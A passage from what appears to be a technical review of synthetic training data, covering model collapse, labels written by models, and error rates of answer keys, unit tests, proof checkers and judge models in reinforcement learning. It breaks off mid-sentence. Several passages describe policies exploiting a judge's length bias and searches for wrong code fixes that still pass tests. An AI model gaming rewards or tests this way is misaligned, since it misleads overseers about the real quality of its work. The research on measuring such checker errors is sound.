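All these scores measure final answers, so they can miss damage to the reasoning. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), models trained on reasoning steps unrelated to the problem performed about as well as models trained on correct steps. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), student models trained on incorrect steps with correct final answers matched or outperformed others on the answers but did worse on the steps. The small models in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* kept nearly all their accuracy after training on partly scrambled reasoning, but none of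 the reasoning they wrote was valid.

These experiments corrupted the steps and left the final answers correct, so they do not show that wrong answers are harmless. A model's written steps may also differ from the computation that produces its answer, so invalid steps do not prove that the model reasoned badly. But a developer who wants people to be able to check a model's reasoning cannot judge the training data by its final answers.

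### Labels written by models

A good model can label almost as accurately as trained annotators on a task with a known answer. The original annotators matched the corrected labels for Nahum and colleagues' 640 text pairs 87% of the time, compared with 83% for GPT-4, 81% for PaLM 2 and only 55% for Llama 3 8B. The corrected labels still contain any mistakes that the annotators and the models shared. Nahum and colleagues estimate that model labels cost between a hundredth and a thousandth as much as human ones.

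The same study also used model labels to repair training data. Where a group of models confidently disagreed with a human label, the researchers either deleted the example or switched its label, then trained a smaller model on the result. This improved the smaller model's performance by up to 4%, while doing the same to random examples did not help. Switching worked better than deleting when the models were highly confident, probably because it kept all the examples. These datasets contained many wrong labels, and in a cleaner dataset more of the switches would introduce errors.

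Model labels can be much worse on other tasks. Jain and colleagues tested models on feedback to student programmers, and most of the models rejected fewer than a quarter of the invalid items.

A judge model that produces preference labels may also favour a response for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as its position, length or resemblance to the judge's own writing. Pan and colleagues note that judge models often favour wordy but factually incorrect responses. The Bradley-Terry model helps show which of these biases is most harmful.

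Suppose the better response leads by 1, so an unbiased judge picks it 73% of the time. A judge that adds a bonus of 0.5 to whichever response comes first will pick the better one 82% of the time when it comes first and 62% when it comes second. If the developer randomizes the order, this judge picks the better one 72% of the time on average, one percentage point below the unbiased judge. The bias then acts much like random error, because a response's position is unrelated to its content. The developer can also ask for each verdict twice, once in each order, and drop pairs where the verdict changes.

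Randomizing the order of the responses does not correct a judge's preference for length. If the judge adds 1.5 to the longer response's score, it picks the better response 92% of the time when that response is longer, but only 38% when it is shorter. A reward model can learn this pattern from the labels, and a policy can exploit it by writing longer responses.

A judge's preference for its own style works the same way, except that a student raises its score by imitating the judge. The bias is hard to notice if the same model also writes the responses, since they all share its style. A judge from another company may reduce this bias but may still share the preference for longer responses. A developer can measure the length bias on a trusted sample by comparing the judge's accuracy when the correct response is longer with its accuracy when the wrong response is longer. The same comparison works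 for style, using whichever response more closely resembles the judge's writing.

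## Repeated training on a model's own output

A developer can train a model on its own output, use the new model to generate the next dataset, and repeat. Each round's mistakes enter the next round's training data, so even random errors can build up instead of averaging out. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality or variety "model collapse".

### The Gaussian example

Collapse can happen even with a Gaussian, or bell curve, which is defined by only its mean and variance (a measure of spread). For example, it can happen when a program fits a Gaussian to the heights of 100 people, draws 100 new heights from it, fits a second Gaussian to those, and continues without using the real heights again.

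The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, sets the variance to the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. The samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance is a little too small on average:

expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × previous variance

With n = 100, each round removes 1% of the variance on average, and about 37% remains after 100 rounds (0.99¹⁰⁰).

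The mean also drifts. It moves about a tenth of a standard deviation in the first round, and after 100 rounds it is typically 0.8 of the original standard deviation from where it started. In the long run, the program produces a single height over and over, typically as far from the true average as a randomly chosen person's height.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n keeps the expected variance constant, but *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. The average stays constant only because a few runs end up with very large variances. With n = 100, the median run has about 36% of its variance left after 100 rounds and 0.004% after 1,000.

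The number of rounds this takes grows roughly in proportion to n, so a loss that takes 100 rounds with 100 samples would take about a million rounds with a million samples. Suresh and colleagues conclude that collapse could be very slow for models trained close to optimally on large datasets. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves that no other way of estimating the Gaussian can fundamentally improve on this rate without outside data.

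### Why rare cases disappear first

If a word makes up one in a million of the words a model produces, there is a 37% chance that a million generated words will not include it. A model that learns from that text only by counting words then gives the missing word a probability of zero, and the word never returns. The frequencies of common words also change at random, but they start much further from zero.

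The table shows the chance that a word survives when every round generates as much text as the original dataset contained. These chances come from a formula by Suresh and colleagues that is accurate for rare words.

| Occurrences in the original data | Still present after 10 rounds | Still present after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 86% |

A fact that only a few documents mention can be lost in the same way. The remaining text may all be true, so checking it for errors would not reveal that the fact is missing.

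### Language models trained on their own text

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, distinguish early collapse, when a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, when its output bears little resemblance to the original data. They tested language models as follows:

1. Fine-tune OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles.
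2. Split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and have the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. The continuations form a synthetic dataset as large as the original.
3. Fine-tune the next model on the synthetic dataset, and repeat.

The study measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, on real articles. Fine-tuning on real articles lowered it from 115 to 34. In later models, trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, but they still predicted the articles better than the model had before any fine-tuning. When each round included a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly, though these models also trained for twice as many passes through the data.

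Later models mostly generated text to which the first model assigned higher probability, as one would expect if rare cases were disappearing. But they also generated some text that the first model would never have produced, so they had acquired new errors.

Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which probably made this worse because it looks for the most probable continuation and therefore favours common phrasing in every round. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) shows that a consistent bias speeds up collapse when a program repeatedly estimates the mean of a Gaussian.

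In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) repeated the experiment with random sampling and no human text in the prompts. Rare words here are those outside the 1,000 most common.

| Fresh human text in each round | Perplexity after 10 rounds | Rare words kept in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 59% |
| 10% | 68 | 69% |
| 30% | 56 | 81% |
| 50% | 52 | 89% |

Training only on generated text doubled perplexity from its starting value of 47. Random sampling alone should have left only 33% of the rare words in the first row. According to Le, more remained because every round restarted from the same pretrained model, which had already learned many rare words from human writing.

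### Replacing and accumulating data

In these experiments, each synthetic dataset replaces the previous one. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues instead kept the original data and added each new synthetic dataset to it. They proved that in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship, the error then stays below a fixed limit no matter how many rounds follow.

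Estimating an average height shows why. Let σ² be the variance of people's heights, and suppose it is known. The average of n real heights has an expected squared error of σ²/n. If each dataset replaces the last, every round adds another σ²/n, so the error after k rounds is k times as large as at the start. If the datasets accumulate, the data from round k makes up only 1/k of the total. Its random error moves the estimate 1/k as far and adds 1/k² as much squared error:

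σ²/n × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, the squared error is 100 times its original size if each round's data replaces the earlier data, and 1.63 times if the data accumulates.

Shumailov and colleagues' theory is therefore compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result. The two differ in whether earlier data, including the real data, stays in the training set. By round 100, real data makes up only 1% of the accumulated total, but that total also includes the early synthetic datasets, which are close to the truth.

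Accumulation requires a growing training set. The more common strategy is to mix some real data into each round. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves that this strategy eventually fails if the share of real data is gradually reduced. In the Gaussian case, a constant share works better with the same total amount of real data.

Le also tested accumulation on a simple model that predicts each word from the two before it, trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or *Moby-Dick*. After 12 rounds of replacement, perplexity was 7.7 times its starting value for Darwin and 4.1 times for *Moby-Dick*. With accumulation, it was 1.3 and 1.4 times its starting value, respectively.

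### What counts as collapse

Accumulation limits the damage, but whether it prevents collapse depends on the definition. Yi and colleagues, who note that researchers have not agreed on one, say a model has collapsed if its long-run error is higher than the first model's. The height estimate collapses by that standard even with accumulation, because its error ends up 1.64 times as large as the first estimate's, but it does not collapse if the error has to grow without limit.

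Other definitions differ even more. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines total collapse as a model that ends up producing one token with certainty. For Suresh and colleagues, a model has collapsed once it forgets a single word. Dohmatob and colleagues use "strong model collapse" for something that can happen in a single round. *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (Keisha, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Dohmatob and colleagues found that even 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. If that 1% has a systematic error, adding more data in the same proportions does not dilute the error.

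Researchers also disagree about which experiments are realistic. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* treats training only on the previous model's output as a worst case that is unlikely in practice. Collapse in that setting is weak evidence that models will collapse when a developer keeps old data and adds new human text.

### Retraining with a verifier

A developer without more real data can still bring in outside information by having a person or a better model reject bad examples. Yi and colleagues analyse this for linear regression:

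1. Fit a model to the real data.
2. Have the model generate synthetic examples.
3. Have an external verifier accept each example that is close enough to what the verifier would predict, and reject the rest.
4. Fit a new model to the accepted examples alone, and go back to step 2.

One round helps if the filter reduces random error by more than the bias it introduces. For a single unknown quantity, with n₀ real observations and n₁ accepted synthetic ones, the condition is approximately

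m/n₁ + m²/n₀ + b² < 1/n₀

Here b measures the verifier's bias, and m, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much random error survives the filter. Errors are in units of the noise variance. (The full condition has another term that combines bias and sample size.)

Suppose there are 100 real observations, m is 0.5 and the verifier is unbiased. The original error is 0.01, and retraining helps once the verifier has accepted at least 67 examples. With 800 accepted examples, the error falls to 0.003. A verifier bias of 0.1 would add 0.01 to that error, making the new model worse than the original. With ten real observations, the original error would be 0.1, and retraining with the same biased verifier would reduce it to about 0.036. The more real data a developer has, the less biased the verifier must be for retraining to help.

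Over many rounds, the model converges on the verifier's estimate, provided that the number of accepted examples keeps growing. Suppose the true value is 9, the first model's estimate is 6, the verifier's estimate is 10, and each round closes a fifth of the gap between model and verifier. The model reaches 8.95 after six rounds, then passes the true value and settles at 10. Its final error of 1 is smaller than its original error of 3, but the error of a model that started at 8.5 would grow from 0.5 to 1. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence without changing the final value.

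Yi and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on 500 real images. As a verifier, they used a classifier trained on real and synthetic images, which selected the most realistic 10% of the generator's output for each digit. After 40 rounds of retraining, the best generator scored 21.2 on a measure of the distance between generated and real images, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without a verifier, quality fell sharply. Weaker verifiers produced smaller gains that stopped early or reversed.

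Their language test is less informative about collapse, because the model did not collapse even without filtering. A small model summarized news articles for 15 rounds, and the researchers kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. The model's score rose and then levelled off, whereas without filtering it fluctuated around its starting value. The filter also relied on human-written summaries, which a developer short of human data might not have.

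A filter can be too strict, even when the verifier is accurate. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, assume a verifier that measures each example's error exactly and accepts the example if its error is below a threshold. Lowering the threshold removes bad examples but leaves fewer to learn from. When training updates only some of the model's parameters, as developers often do to save computation, the model's error can first fall and then rise as the threshold drops.

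Sheen and Zhou also find that some extra randomness in the generated answers can help. If the model always gives nearly the same answer to a question, the verifier can accept or reject it but has no better one to select. When training updates all the parameters and the threshold is well below the level of added noise, repeated filtering can quickly remove the first model's error. This analysis concerns how strict to make a good verifier and does not cover the biased verifiers that Yi and colleagues study.

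A model's confidence in its own output is a doubtful substitute for an external verifier. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* argues that filtering by internal confidence can prevent collapse under certain conditions. But when Le kept the half of OPT-125m's output to which the model gave the highest probability, only 5% of the rare words remained, compared with 57% for a random half. The two studies may measure confidence differently, but Le's result shows the risk of filtering this way, since a model tends to give high probability to common text, whether or not it is true.

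In Le's simpler model trained on Darwin, a filter that favoured rare words kept 56% of them instead of 20%, but it also kept mistakes, so perplexity rose more than it did without a filter.

### Facts and fluency

Perplexity and vocabulary do not directly measure whether a model's answers are true. Keisha and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on Wikipedia text that was 25%, 50% or 100% synthetic. They tested it on five school and general-knowledge subjects. With 25% or 50% synthetic text, the model kept answering in the right format while its accuracy fell. With 100%, its answers eventually became gibberish.

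One question was about Spain's motives in the Americas, based on a passage about Hernando Cortés. When 25% of its training text was synthetic, the model at first correctly chose expanding Spanish territory. By the sixth round, it chose "Escaping oppression at home" with 94% confidence. The experiment used one small model and 100 questions per subject, so it shows that a model can stay fluent as it becomes less accurate, but not how common this is.

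*FORTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the opposite when training Llama 3.2 1B in six stages. At each stage, the model rewrote all the earlier training text, and the researchers added a new batch of real text. The model's score on a grammar test fell from 75.1% to 63.3%, while its score on questions about facts rose from 64.0% to 69.2%.

The rise probably came from the new text, because accuracy fell quickly on facts from the first batch, which the model rewrote at every stage. Average accuracy across old and new facts can therefore rise while the model loses the old ones. Ignoring tokens during training if the model already predicted them with over 90% confidence slowed the decline on old facts.

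Statements can also become out of date even when models copy them perfectly. Le tested this by inventing 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and training OPT-125m for ten rounds on sentences about where they lived. In some runs, people moved between rounds. The human text gave their current cities, while the synthetic text repeated what the previous model had learned.

For each fact, let φ be the chance that fresh text teaches it, s the chance that the model's own text preserves it, and u the chance that it changes between rounds. The share of facts that the model knows, q, then follows

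next q = φ + (1 − φ) × s × (1 − u) × q

With φ at 20% and s at 80%, the model eventually gets 56% of the facts right if nobody moves, but 41% if a fifth of the people move in each round. Le measured φ and s in runs where nobody moved, then used the formula to predict accuracy in the other runs. For moderately common facts, the predictions were off by 2.3 percentage points on average. The formula did not work for the most common facts, or when each model's training started from the previous model's weights.

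With 30% fresh text and nobody moving to a new city, models that restarted from the original pretrained weights got 19% of the facts right, compared with 55% for models trained only on fresh text. Models that continued from the previous weights got 65% right, because they added new facts to those they had already learned. But when 40% of the people moved in each round, the continued models gave an outdated city for 21% of people, compared with 8% for the restarted models.

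An outdated answer does not track the truth, but a filter that checks only whether an answer was once correct would accept it.

### Machine-written text in pretraining data

Developers who pretrain models on web pages may be unintentionally training on earlier models' output. The amount they collect is hard to establish. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues cite a 2022 projection by the consultancy Gartner that most new training data could be machine-generated by 2030. They also cite an analysis that found synthetic material in LAION-5B, a large dataset used to train image generators.

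Measuring the share of text that is machine-written requires a way to recognize it. Watermarks, hidden patterns that mark a model's output, could help, but few developers use them. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that earlier studies of collapse give no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled collection of text is contaminated. Many pages also mix human and machine writing, so the measured share depends partly on what counts as machine-written. An accurate figure for the web could still differ from the share in a training set, because developers filter what they collect and can reuse older data.

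The supply of human knowledge may also shrink as people rely on models. In Le's mathematical model, people can either find an answer themselves or ask an AI system for free. If finding an answer uses up 30% of the value of getting it right, people keep switching to the AI system until its accuracy falls to 70%, where the two choices are equally good. If they can check the system's answers for 5% of that value and look up the truth when an answer is wrong, its accuracy settles at about 93%. Le has not tested these predictions with real users.

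The effect of machine-written web text on deployed models is still unknown. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small model because repeatedly pretraining a large one was too expensive, and the other language-model experiments here also used small models. In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues describe the evidence as fragmented, with studies measuring collapse in different ways.

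Web text also differs from the synthetic data in these experiments. People often choose or edit a model's output before publishing it, so they act as a kind of verifier, though a confident tone may sway them. The text also comes from many models, which share only some of their errors. To measure the overall effect, a developer would have to train large models on datasets that differ only in their share of machine-written text, which requires identifying that text.

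## How often automatic checkers and judge models are wrong

An automatic checker compares each response with a standard, such as an answer key, a set of tests or a list of criteria. It gives a wrong result if it compares them incorrectly or if the standard is wrong.

### Wrong answer keys

Most answer keys come from people and contain mistakes, as other human labels do. Gupta and Joshi report that wrong reference solutions affect 11% of HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and about 20% of PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked the individual steps of model-written maths solutions. Keys for harder questions are not necessarily better. In June 2026, the research institute Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult maths questions.

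Suppose an answer key is wrong for 10% of questions and the checker compares answers to it perfectly. A model that answers everything correctly will score 90%, so the false negative rate is 10%. The false positive rate stays close to zero as long as the model's wrong answers rarely match the key's. But if the key contains a mistake that models also tend to make, such as counting a fence's posts instead of its gaps, the checker accepts that mistake whenever a model makes it.

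These errors are systematic because the checker rejects every correct response to an affected question. An incomplete answer key causes similar errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected a model's "wrong" answers to use as false labels, but 16.4% of them were correct, because the key omitted valid answers or the comparison failed.

### Answer matching

A matching rule extracts the final answer from a response, standardizes its notation and tests whether it equals the answer key. If the rule compares characters, it rejects "0.5" when the key is "1/2". Converting both to numbers first fixes this, but the rule then needs a tolerance because some fractions have no exact decimal form. With a tolerance of 0.01% of the correct value, the rule accepts 0.33333 for 1/3 and rejects 0.333, but it also accepts 10,001 when the key is 10,000.

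*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measured how often verifiers reject correct answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as turning a fraction into a decimal or adding a full stop. Any rejection of a rewrite is therefore a false negative, so nobody has to judge disputed cases.

Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers they are supposed to handle. One string-based rule rejected 25.4% of rewrites that changed a fraction to a decimal or the reverse. Two settings of the same program, Math-Verify, had the two lowest overall scores and disagreed on 49.9% of rewrites. Under the default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. For example, it accepted one half written as a fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop.

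The checker with the 0.01% tolerance wrongly accepted 16% of answers that were off by one. It accepted all of these answers when the correct value was at least 10,000 and none when it was smaller.

Whether a rejection is an error can depend on what the question asks for. A checker that rejects 12/36 when the key is 1/3 is right if the question asks for the simplest form and wrong otherwise. Xin therefore counted a rejection as an error only if the checker was said to handle that kind of answer. The figures also don't predict how often a checker rejects real responses, since models use some of these notations more often than others.

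In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three matching rules on real responses from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The table shows the false negative rates.

| Questions | Verl rule | Qwen-Math rule | Hugging Face rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| DeepScaleR | 14% | 6% | 6% |
| ORZ-Math | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 22% | 14% | 12% |
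| WebInstruct-Verified (physics, finance and others) | 65% | 42% | 53% |

The first four sets contain maths questions, and on these the three rules accepted between 86% and 93% of correct answers on average. Answers in the last set are more varied and harder to compare by rule. For example, the rules rejected 45° when the answer key was π/4, although the question asked for an angle.

The rules' precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was at least 99% in maths and 98% in the last set. Even at 99% precision, the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers that are accepted) can be above 1%. If 800 of 1,000 answers are correct and a rule with that precision accepts 704 in total, about 7 of the accepted answers are wrong, which is 3.5% of the 200 wrong answers.

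This test used GPT-4o's verdicts on whether each answer matched the answer key as its standard. Two people checked 1,000 of these verdicts and nearly always agreed with them. But GPT-4o was told to compare the answers without solving the problem, so the test doesn't detect errors in the key.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, report a much larger share of mistaken rejections, 38.5%. They examined 226,000 maths responses that another rule had rejected, and counted a rejection as mistaken if two language models both judged the answer correct. A manual check of 200 of these mistaken rejections found that the models had misjudged only one. The most common cause of mistaken rejections was a difference in language, such as words in an answer where the key had only symbols, followed by differences in formatting and notation.

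The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, so it is not a false negative rate. Suppose again that 800 of 1,000 answers are correct. A rule that accepts no wrong answers and has a false negative rate of 14% would reject 112 correct answers and all 200 wrong ones, so 36% of its rejections would be mistakes. The rules in the two studies may therefore be of similar quality.

### Unit tests

A wrong program passes its unit tests if it handles every tested input correctly. Suppose a program fails on one input in 20 and each test uses a random input. Ten tests miss the error 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), while 800 tests will almost certainly find it. If the program fails on only one input in 10,000, even 800 tests miss the error 92% of the time.

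Gupta and Joshi cite a study that expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, which lowered models' measured pass rates by as much as 28.9%. Extra tests can also be wrong. On MBPP, another set of short exercises, the original tests accepted 15.3% of a model's programs that a longer set rejected, but on inspection only about half of these programs were actually incorrect.

Tests can also reject correct programs, for example by calling a function under a name that the task never specified. In each of the 500 tasks in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, a model must fix a problem in real software, and tests determine whether the fix works. OpenAI audited 138 of these tasks in February 2026 and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions.

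OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because models often failed them, so the figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks it found make up 16.4% of all 500, and the true share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362. In another 2026 audit, OpenAI reported flaws in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind.

SWE-bench Verified has false positives as well. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which an automated attacker looked for fixes that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests. It found one for 18.4% of the sampled tasks in a single attempt and for 28.5% when it could keep trying. These figures measure how many tasks have a loophole that a deliberate search can find, and an ordinary wrong fix would pass less often.

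The loopholes are hard to close automatically. When language models wrote extra tests to close them, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the reference solution, replacing false positives with false negatives. A developer can catch this defect by running new tests on a solution known to work, but a test that passes this check can still reject other valid solutions.

### Formal proofs

The main risk with formal proofs is a formal statement that does not match the original problem. For example, someone might formalize "subtracting one from a number makes it smaller" as

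for every natural number n, n − 1 < n

In the proof assistant Lean, natural numbers start at zero, so Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0. A statement about n − 1 that is true in ordinary arithmetic can therefore be false in Lean when n = 0, and then even a model that understands the mathematics can never prove it. The opposite problem arises when a statement's assumptions contradict each other. A model can validly prove anything from "x is greater than 3 and less than 2", including that 1 = 2, and Lean will accept the proof.

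Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 possible problems and proved 398 of them mechanically. They also cite a system that has a model translate an answer into a formal statement before proving it. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct, so an exact checker does not make the whole process exact if the translation before it is unreliable.

Simpler programs can check some mathematical answers without a full proof. One such program tests whether a model's example disproves a claim. For *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), one of the researchers reviewed 177 of the program's verdicts and agreed with 99 of 101 acceptances and 74 of 76 rejections. In one disputed case, the model correctly said that the claim was true and had no counterexample, but the program marked the answer wrong because it required a counterexample.

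### Judge models

A judge model can recognize that 45° and π/4 are the same angle without a rule for it, but it may also accept answers that a rule would reject. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a judge with a matching rule on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. The judge produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, while the rule produced no false positives and 10.4% false negatives.

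These percentages are shares of all 500 answers, so they understate the error rates. If a share w of the answers was wrong, the judge's Youden's J is

J = 1 − 0.336 / w − 0.162 / (1 − w)

The judge's J is at most about 0.04, which it reaches if 59% of the answers are wrong. Its verdicts therefore carried almost no information, whatever the actual share of wrong answers was. If the rule graded the same answers and 59% of them were wrong, its J would be about 0.75.

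Other judges do much better, especially when they only have to compare an answer with a key. In Huang and colleagues' maths tests, the small general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B had a precision of at least 97.9% and accepted 88% to 95% of correct answers, close to the performance of the best rules.

Judging is harder when the model checks only answers that a rule has already rejected. On average, 17% of these answers were correct. Qwen2.5-7B accepted about half of the correct ones, and 16% of the answers it accepted were wrong. The best model trained specifically for checking accepted 86% of the correct ones, and 10% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

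Developers can combine the two methods by running the rule first and sending only the rejected answers to the judge. With a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, this raised the share of correct answers accepted from about 93% to 96%, while precision stayed at about 98%. Because answers the rule accepts skip the judge, the judge can correct the rule's false negatives without adding new ones, but it can add false positives.

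*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a strict matching rule with an 8-billion-parameter judge on 400 maths responses. Whenever the two disagreed, the judge accepted a response that the rule did not, often because it gave credit for unfinished work. The paper reports no false positives for the rule in this sample, but comparing the two verdicts cannot reveal a wrong answer that both accepted. The paper also estimates that the rule rejected a correct answer, or used a defective key, for about 8.7% of graded responses.

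A model can also err towards rejection. Gupta and Joshi report that AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for maths, accepted only 2% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, giving it a J of 0.59. The wrong responses in that test were made by corrupting correct ones, and may be easier to spot than mistakes a model makes naturally.

Some judge models accept answers that are empty or contain only stock phrases, and larger models don't reliably avoid this error. Adding judges helps less than expected because they tend to make the same mistakes.

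How well a judge assesses reasoning is particularly hard to measure because there is usually no answer key for the individual steps. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a model reviewed 105 solutions to graduate-level science questions that a step-by-step verification procedure had certified. It rejected the reasoning in 34, although 25 of those had the right final answer. Those 25 solutions could have reached the right answer through bad reasoning, or the reviewing model could be mistaken. No person checked its verdicts, and the solutions it saw left out some intermediate information.

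### Rubrics

For open-ended tasks, such as giving medical advice, a developer can write a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points for each. A judge model decides which criteria a response meets, and the response's reward is the total of the points for those criteria. Mistakes can come from either the judge or the rubric.

A judge's errors partly average out across a long rubric if they are independent. Suppose a judge credits 10% of the criteria that a response fails to meet and misses 7% of those it meets. On a ten-point rubric, a response that deserves 5 points gets 5.15 on average (5 × 0.93 + 5 × 0.1), and one that deserves 9 gets 8.47. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 3.3, but the better response still scores higher on average.

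Gupta and Joshi cite error rates for a weak judge, measured against the verdicts of a panel of stronger models. On medical rubrics, false positives were 10.3% and false negatives were 6.8%. For science, they were 19.8% and 4.4%. These figures exclude any mistakes that the judge and the panel share.

Judges differ more on difficult criteria. On the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, 18 judges had a balanced accuracy between 55.65% and 84.81%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria the response meets and its accuracy on criteria the response does not meet. It equals (1 + J) / 2, so the judges' J values ranged from 0.11 to 0.70. Physicians also disagreed on 22.5% of such verdicts in the HealthBench data, so some apparent errors may come from criteria that people interpret differently.

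A judge that applies a rubric perfectly can still give wrong scores if the rubric is bad. For example, a rubric for questions about chest pain might give points for recommending emergency care, asking about other medication and using plain language, but deduct none for false statements. A response that does all three and also invents a dangerous dose would get full marks.

Rubric quality is hard to express as an error rate, because that would require a complete list of what a good response contains. One indirect comparison suggests that a reference answer helps the person or model writing the rubric. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, training with rubrics written with reference answers gave a HealthBench score of 35.9, compared with 32.0 for rubrics written without them.

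### How error rates change as models improve

The share of a checker's rejections that are mistakes rises as the graded model improves, even if the checker's error rates stay the same. The table shows this for a hypothetical checker that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones.

| Correct answers | Mistaken rejections per 1,000 answers | Share of all rejections that are mistakes |
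|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 2% |
| 50% | 50 | 9% |
| 80% | 80 | 29% |
| 90% | 90 | 47% |
| 95% | 95 | 66% |

When a model answers most questions correctly, many of its remaining "failures" may be correct answers that the checker rejected. This helps explain why OpenAI found so many flawed tests among the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed. Checking the tasks that models often fail is an efficient way to find flawed tests, but it will not reveal tests that accept wrong programs.

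The checker's error rates can also change with the model being checked. Huang and colleagues found that matching rules rejected more correct answers from stronger models, because these models solved questions whose answers were harder to compare. Suppose a rule rejects 2% of correct answers that are single numbers and 20% of those that are long formulas. If 95% of a weak model's correct answers are single numbers and the rest are long formulas, the rule's false negative rate is 2.9%. If a stronger model also solves harder questions, so that only 60% of its correct answers are single numbers, the same rule's false negative rate is 9.2%.

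False positives can also become more common for judges that work without an answer key. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the share of wrong answers that a judge accepted rose from 32% to 83% as the model writing the answers became stronger. A stronger model's mistakes are likely to be more plausible, and they occur on harder questions, which the judge may not be able to solve either. The judge also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the questions, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

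There is less evidence about how error rates change during training. In one study, 39% of the rubric criteria that a weak medical judge newly credited were credited wrongly, and this share rose to 65% as training went on. A stronger judge showed no such trend. Xu and colleagues found that about 20% of responses during two training runs were correct answers that the rule had rejected. By the end, around half of the questions had been affected at least once, but this is a running total that can only rise, so it does not show that the rule was getting worse.

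Accuracy measured before training can therefore become out of date. Cai and colleagues describe an inexpensive way to keep track of a matching rule's false negative rate:

1. At each training step, pick about 10% of the rejected answers at random and send them to a small judge model.
2. Count how many of these rejections the judge overturns, and multiply by ten to estimate the number of correct answers that the rule rejected.
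3. Divide this estimate by the sum of itself and the number of accepted answers.
4. Average the result with those from earlier steps, giving the earlier average 90% of the weight, so that chance variation in one step has little effect.

For example, if the rule accepts 600 of 1,000 answers and the judge overturns 9 of 40 sampled rejections, about 90 of the 400 rejected answers were correct. The estimated false negative rate is 90 / 690, or 13%.

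The method assumes that every answer the rule accepts is correct and that the judge makes no mistakes. If the judge accepts 5% of the wrong answers it checks, the estimate rises to about 15%. If the judge became more lenient as the model's mistakes became more plausible, the rule would appear to get worse. The developer therefore still needs people to check some of the judge's verdicts on recent responses.

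## What wrong rewards do in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a checker's errors can slow the policy's progress, stop it early or undo it, depending on which responses the checker misjudges.

### Group relative policy optimization

The usual algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. It works as follows:

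1. The policy writes several responses to the same question, for example eight.
2. The checker gives each response a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how the response compares with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

4. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size.

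If the checker accepts two of eight responses, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each accepted response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one gets −0.58. If the checker accepts seven, the single rejected response gets −2.65, so a verdict has more effect when it is rare. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

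### Why random errors scale learning by J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do to these advantages. A correct response earns an average reward of 1 minus the false negative rate, and a wrong one earns an average equal to the false positive rate. The difference between the two is Youden's J. Subtracting the group's average leaves this difference unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation, σ, gives

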